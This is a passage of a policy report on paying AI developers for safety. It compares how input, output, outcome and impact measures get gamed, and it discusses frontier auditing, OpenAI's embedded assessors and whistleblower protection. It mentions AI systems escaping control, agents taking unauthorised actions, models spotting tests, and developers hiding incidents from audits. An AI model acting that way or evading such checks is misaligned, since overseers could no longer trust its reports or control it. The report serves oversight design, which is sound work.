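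According to Trout, insurance has the most potential where other pressures on a company are weak. A developer with $10 billion in assets can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the last $90 billion gives it no financial reason to be careful. Overconfident founders and competition for market share can also lead to too little caution. Insurance adds less for small risks and faulty products, because customers already punish companies for those.

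Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this, since ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and proposes a law requiring developers to insure specifically against catastrophes. Ideally, the few major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covers them all. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through an insurance company of its own.

A single insurer would not be tempted to undercut rivals, but the funder would have no other quotes to compare. If developers jointly owned the insurer, they would have a reason to watch one another, because they would share the cost of a disaster, but they might also all prefer low premiums and lenient inspections.

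A premium also reflects only the losses the policy covers. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion and a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage, even an accurate premium reflects only 1 percent of that damage. An insurer may also take decades to find out that its price was wrong. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, the insurer has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a claim.

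If Trout is right, insurance can improve behaviour most when the risk is catastrophic, but premiums measure harm most reliably when losses are common, because insurers then have plenty of claims to learn from. A funder could reasonably use premiums to compare developers' everyday risks, while treating the price of catastrophe cover as one informed opinion.

### Harms that no trial can measure in time

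Suppose each leading AI developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a safety programme halves that chance. By the sample-size formula, a trial would need about 4,700 years of one developer's operation with the programme and another 4,700 without it. With ten developers, five in each group, the trial would last more than 900 years and include about 70 catastrophes.

Nobody knows the starting risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, so evaluators can't calculate how large a trial should be. A worldwide catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or a pandemic engineered with AI's help, would also harm people in both the treatment and control groups, leaving no comparison. Insurers couldn't settle the question afterwards if the disaster destroyed them too.

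A timely trial also can't measure some slower harms. If relying on AI gradually made people worse at checking its work, the damage might take years to appear, and by then there might be few people left to compare with who had never relied on it. Someone who stole a model's weights could misuse them long after the contract ends.

Trials can measure steps that might lead to a catastrophe. Within months, a developer can test whether a barrier keeps agents inside a sandbox, or whether a filter stops novices from completing a dangerous laboratory task. But there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how much a better result lowers the risk, so developers have to estimate this by reasoning about how a catastrophe could happen.

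## Which tier best resists gaming

Developers can game all four tiers, so a funder needs to know which kinds of gaming it can catch and how much harm the others would do.

### Four rival answers

People who favour outcome contracts object to rewarding activity. Standerfer and Schaefer complained about "dollars and widgets" and wanted charity-rating sites to add outcome indicators. Besharov and colleagues summarise their argument as being that counts of money and services don't show whether anybody's life improved. On this view, a contract that pays for 2,000 useless tests has failed even if the developer ran them all honestly.

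The Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that works with governments, argues that paying for outcomes doesn't produce good ones. It says providers manipulate their data and hire extra people to do so, while outcomes outside the contract stagnate or get worse. It also argues that hundreds of factors produce an outcome, most of them beyond a provider's influence, so nobody can really buy or deliver one. It wants buyers to pay for experimentation and learning instead.

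The Centre's complaints about manipulation of outcomes apply equally to outputs, and it doesn't compare the two. It makes a stronger point about attribution, citing the UK's National Audit Office as concluding that payment by results suits only outcomes directly attributable to a service. The Centre adds that this means "almost never". But the difficulty of attributing outcomes is also the main argument for measuring impact.

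Maureen Pirog, a professor at Indiana University, made that argument at the Moscow conference where Besharov spoke. She said most incentive programmes don't consider what would have happened without the services they reward, so bonuses often fail to reach the most effective programmes and may hurt the worst-off clients. For example, a job centre that accepts only people who would have found work anyway will score higher than one that takes hard cases. Subtracting the jobs people would have found anyway removes that advantage, at least in principle.

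Measuring impact doesn't remove luck, though. Kevin Hollenbeck and David Pavelchek used ten years of records from Washington State to compare people in training programmes with similar people outside them. In the 2000s, the programmes' impact on job placement mostly rose and fell with the economy, so a bonus for impact would have paid the same training centre more in a boom.

Auditors give a fourth answer, that who does the measuring matters more than which tier is measured. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They don't favour one tier, and want auditors to examine inputs such as computing budgets as well as models and safety decisions. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI companies, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they have an interest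 in more auditing. They also know better than most people what companies keep from assessors.

### Hospital targets in England

English hospitals are a good test of what happens when a government puts heavy pressure on one measure. From 2001 to 2005, each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services, got an annual rating of zero to three stars that depended heavily on a few key targets. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the published ratings as naming and shaming.

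Waiting times were a priority, and Nicholas Timmins judged that they fell "sharply and steadily" and that "targets and terror" undoubtedly worked in England. He is quoted on a page from the LSE, where Gwyn Bevan taught.

That doesn't settle whether patients were better off overall. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, argue that the system assumed that the part it measured could stand for the whole, and that errors and gaming didn't matter. They test both assumptions against evidence of reported successes and of gaming, and consider whether the auditing was adequate.

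A hospital can hit a target without lying. For example, a hypothetical eye clinic has 100 appointments a week and needs 50 of them for follow-ups. A target covers only the wait for a first appointment, so the clinic moves 20 follow-up slots to new patients. The measured wait gets shorter, and an auditor would find it accurately reported. But the number of overdue follow-ups grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year, and some of those patients may be losing their sight.

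Something similar happened in Turkey with an output measure. The health ministry began paying doctors and other professionals monthly bonuses for the work they did, which could be worth several times their base pay. Gulbiye Yasar and Pinar Guven-Uslu, whose conference paper Besharov and colleagues summarise, found that staff worked longer hours in the ministry's facilities and treated more patients. There was also some evidence that staff cooperated less, became more reluctant to admit complex patients, and put less effort into work that didn't count towards the bonus.

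In both countries, strong incentives improved the measured number. Waiting times are closer than treatment counts to what patients want, but they were still gamed.

### When job centres reported their results

Providers can also game when a result is counted. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied this in the US government's job-training system, where local centres had some control over when a trainee's result entered the statistics.

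Suppose a centre wins a bonus if at least 70 percent of the trainees it reports this year have jobs. It has 100 trainees, and 65 of them find work. If it reports everyone, it scores 65 percent and gets nothing. If it keeps ten of the unemployed trainees on its books until next year, it scores 65 out of 90, or 72 percent, and wins the bonus. (These figures are invented.)

The ten failures will count eventually, but this practice can still do harm if it takes staff time and other resources away from useful work. Courty and Marschke tested for this harm and found that the practice damaged the programme's true goal. The programme's measures were outcomes, so this is direct evidence against the idea that paying for outcomes prevents gaming.

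An AI developer could do the same by leaving an incident "under investigation" until the payment date has passed. A contract can prevent most of this by counting incidents by the date they happened and reopening earlier payments when past incidents come to light.

Gaming is usually hidden, but Courty and Marschke propose a statistical test for it in *A General Test of Gaming*. They compare how closely a measure correlates with the organisation's true goal before and after rewards depend on it. If the correlation drops, people are probably gaming the measure. Data from a public organisation supported this hypothesis.

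A funder with many grantees could use this test. Suppose that across 30 developers, those with better test scores used to have clearly fewer incidents, but this link nearly vanished after the funder began paying for scores. That would be a warning sign of gaming. The correlation would also fall if every developer improved and their scores bunched together near the top, so the funder should check the spread of scores before accusing anyone. The funder also needs a trustworthy measure of the true goal, which it often lacks.

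### Nine systems in five sectors

*Toward a Culture of Consequences* (Stecher, Camm and colleagues, 2010), from the US research organisation RAND, is the broadest comparison. It examined nine systems that linked incentives to performance in child care, education, health care, emergency preparedness and transport. They included the No Child Left Behind school law, bonuses for doctors and hospitals, and fines for carmakers that missed fuel-efficiency standards.

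The RAND study can't rank the tiers. It combined a review of existing research with a day-and-a-half workshop, and RAND chose the cases partly to suit its staff's expertise. The study found that incentives change what providers do, but it found little evidence on whether the systems achieved their goals.

Stecher and colleagues conclude that such a system can work under the right conditions, including a widely shared goal, measures that are unambiguous and easy to observe, and incentives for people who control the relevant work. These conditions rarely all hold. Nearly everyone wants AI agents to delete fewer files, for example, but it can be very hard to tell whether a deletion was unauthorised.

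No tier does best on all of their criteria for choosing a measure, which should be cheap, understandable, close to the goal, within the provider's control and hard to manipulate. Inputs do well on cost and control, and outcomes on closeness to the goal. Designers seem to prefer measures that are cheap or already available, which may be one reason so many systems reward things other than outcomes.

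Koning and Heinrich (2013) summarise similarly mixed findings from earlier research. Some evidence suggests that performance-based contracts raise measured performance, often with distortions, and some governments have gone back to fixed payments. A funder that finds its measure badly gamed should consider doing the same, which is better than continuing to pay for results on that measure because the contract was hard to negotiate.

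### Comparing the tiers

The table compares the tiers on the gaming moves that earlier sections described. The costs are rough judgements for a large AI developer.

| Tier | Usual gaming move | What detects it | Cost of checking | Damage if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Relabelling ordinary work as safety | The whole budget, in the same categories every year | Low | The funder pays for nothing extra |
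| Output | Choosing easy tests or training for known ones | Secret tests chosen by outsiders | Moderate, because tests wear out | Customers trust an unsafe agent |
| Outcome | Overlooking, hiding or reclassifying incidents | Planted incidents, victims' reports and direct access to logs | High, because checking never stops | Victims get no warning, and engineers can't learn from the failures |
| Impact | Picking a flattering comparison | Random assignment, a plan fixed in advance and outside reanalysis | Highest | The funder renews a useless programme, and others copy it |

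Inputs are the hardest to fake outright, but spending doesn't prove that anybody is safer.

Hiding outcomes probably does the most damage, because a hidden break-in leaves its victim exposed, while a relabelled budget wastes money. This is a reason to require developers to report incidents, and to be careful about paying them based on the incident count.

Impact measures have one advantage over outcome measures that is easy to miss. Suppose the invented developer runs a randomised trial, and its agents take 25 unauthorised actions per million sessions with the safety programme and 30 without it. The rate before the trial was 40. At $100,000 per point, its pay depends on what it hides:

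| What the developer hides | Outcome contract | Impact contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Half the incidents in both groups | $2.75 million | $250,000 |
| Half the incidents in the programme group only | $2.75 million | $1.75 million |

(The outcome contract pays for the programme group's improvement on 40.)

Hiding incidents always earns the developer more under the outcome contract, but under the impact contract, hiding them evenly across the groups halves the payment, because the difference between the groups shrinks along with the rates. The developer then gains from hiding incidents only if it knows which incidents belong to which group. To prevent this, a funder can have an outsider assign the groups and remove the labels before anyone decides what counts as an incident, as Active Site did for the judges in its laboratory trial.

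A randomised trial with blinded counting resists gaming best. However, it cannot be used for catastrophes, is slow for rare harms, and is hard to keep blind when the developer owns the logs. If the comparison is with another company instead of a random group, a developer gains as much from hiding its own incidents as it does under an outcome contract.

Most funders will have to choose between output and outcome measures. An output measure can be safer to tie funding to if an outsider chooses and runs the tests, because the outsider then produces the result. Counting incidents, an outcome measure, relies on the developer's records even when an honest outsider does the counting, because the incidents happen on the developer's systems.

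The auditors are largely right that independence matters more than the tier, but independence can't fix a badly chosen measure. The inspector general confirmed that the Social Security Administration had calculated its telephone waits accurately, even though those figures did not count the time callers waited for a callback.

### Checks that work at any tier

A random audit can expose hidden incidents only if its sample includes them. Suppose there are 25 unauthorised actions per million sessions and the developer has hidden ten of them. An auditor who reads 200 sessions at random has about a 0.2 percent chance of opening one of the hidden cases.

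If a simple filter, such as one for deleted files or new network connections, picks out 1,000 sessions that include all 25 incidents, an auditor who reads 200 of them has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one hidden case. The auditor should design the filter, because a developer could write one that misses the incidents it wants to hide.

The penalty for hiding incidents has to rise as the chance of detection falls. If hiding an incident earns $100,000 and an audit catches one hidden incident in five, a developer that cares only about money will stop hiding them once the fine exceeds $400,000 per incident, on top of repaying the $100,000. If the audit catches one in 20, the fine has to exceed $1.9 million. A small contract can't easily include penalties that large, so large bonuses work poorly with cheap audits.

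Unannounced tests stop a developer from preparing for a particular day, but a developer can prepare for a test of a finished model just before release because it knows when the test will come. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion, but OpenAI's own dates support it, since they show that the attack happened during internal testing.

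A surprise for the company may still be obvious to the model, so auditors also need tests that look like ordinary work.

Paired measures reveal gaming that moves a problem elsewhere. The eye clinic should count overdue follow-ups as well as measuring waiting times, and an AI agent's incident rate should be reported with the number of legitimate tasks it refused. Stecher and colleagues suggest using a separate measure to check whether reported gains are real. It's best not to tie funding to the second measure, because that gives the developer a reason to game both. Two measures can still miss a third problem, so a funder should change the pair occasionally.

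### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor would also judge a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, because a model can do harm even if it never reaches a customer.

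They propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. At Level 2, auditors use more of the company's private information and rely less on its statements. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

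This scale is useful to a funder because "independently audited" is otherwise vague. A Level 1 audit could confirm a test score, but it would be weak protection against a developer that deliberately kept incidents out of its logs.

Under the proposed rules, auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to find alternatives to having the audited company pay for audits, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Auditors would choose their own metrics and protect their criteria from gaming, while companies could correct factual errors.

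An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. In the invented contract, a clean audit in January shouldn't trigger a payment in July if the developer has since replaced the agent.

They recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules. A single funder has trouble getting access, and this would help because a large buyer can insist on terms that a small one can't. It wouldn't help if the government wanted fewer safeguards.

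### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has started the most ambitious test of outside measurement so far. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

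On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
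| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no fee; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

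(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.)

Most of this work checks outputs, such as tests and monitoring. METR's search for misbehaviour during training and Apollo's check on whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use come closer to outcomes. Nobody is measuring impact. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That seems a serious omission when so many laws depend on companies following their own written frameworks.

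The assessors have much less access than an employee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Many of the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack reached OpenAI's staff, so staff conversations are an obvious place to look for problems that never became official incidents.

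Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the assessors' staff in many cases, choose whom they speak to, and give each organisation different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Screening staff for security is reasonable, but different terms are harder to defend because they make it difficult to tell whether one assessor found less because there was less to find or because its terms were more restrictive.

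OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. No law required OpenAI to give this access. The pilot is a real improvement on giving testers a few days with a finished model, but it still doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

The publication terms matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

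Under a stricter limit, Transluce can publish results only about released models, though it will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Australian intrusions happened during internal training and testing, so this limit could keep the most worrying cases from the public.

The best protection against gaming in these agreements is the evaluators' right to describe the agreements' limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", and Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Like a log of refused requests for computing power, this shows outsiders what the company didn't want examined.

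Apollo has already used its right to complain. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was interpreting the scope as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

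A funder should decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive assessment. If it counts as a pass, a developer with something to hide will restrict access. The $260,000 holdback in the invented contract should therefore be paid only if the assessor confirms the result. The contract must also list the access the assessor will need, or an assessor could block the payment by repeatedly demanding more.

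### Protecting people who report gaming

Employees can catch gaming that no audit would find, because they know which incidents someone reclassified and why. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns and affirms their right to go to government agencies. It has included an anonymous hotline since April 2024. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a leading AI company. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

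A written policy is an output, and staff will judge it by what happens to colleagues. Before the November announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and argues that the firings could discourage others whether or not they were justified. All three have since criticised the assessors' terms. One, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

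Under the agreement with Apollo, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report a hidden incident without the company knowing would have to go to a government agency instead. A funder could offer another route by naming in the contract an independent person whom any employee may contact in confidence. The contract could also make retaliation a reason to withhold payment.
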